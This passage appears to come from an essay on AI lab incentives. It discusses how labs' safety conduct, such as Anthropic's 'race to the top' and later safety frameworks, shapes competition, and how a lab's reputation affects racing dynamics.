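Comparisons between similar companies also suggest that labs can behave differently under the same incentives. Google and Meta both earn most of their revenue from advertising and could both survive falling behind in AI for a while, yet their safety grades are far apart. Conduct can also change the incentives. Amodei says that Anthropic set out to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. There is some evidence that this worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote frameworks after Anthropic did, and California later made frameworks compulsory. But competition then led all three companies to weaken their promises to pause. Labs seem more likely to follow a good example when doing so requires little sacrifice, so one lab's conduct probably matters more for testing and openness than for speed.

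If Fudenberg and Koh are right about the middle range, a lab's reputation can also affect how safe the race is. Rivals have a reason to race if they wrongly believe the lab is reckless, and if they wrongly trust it, it can build a lead while they hold back.
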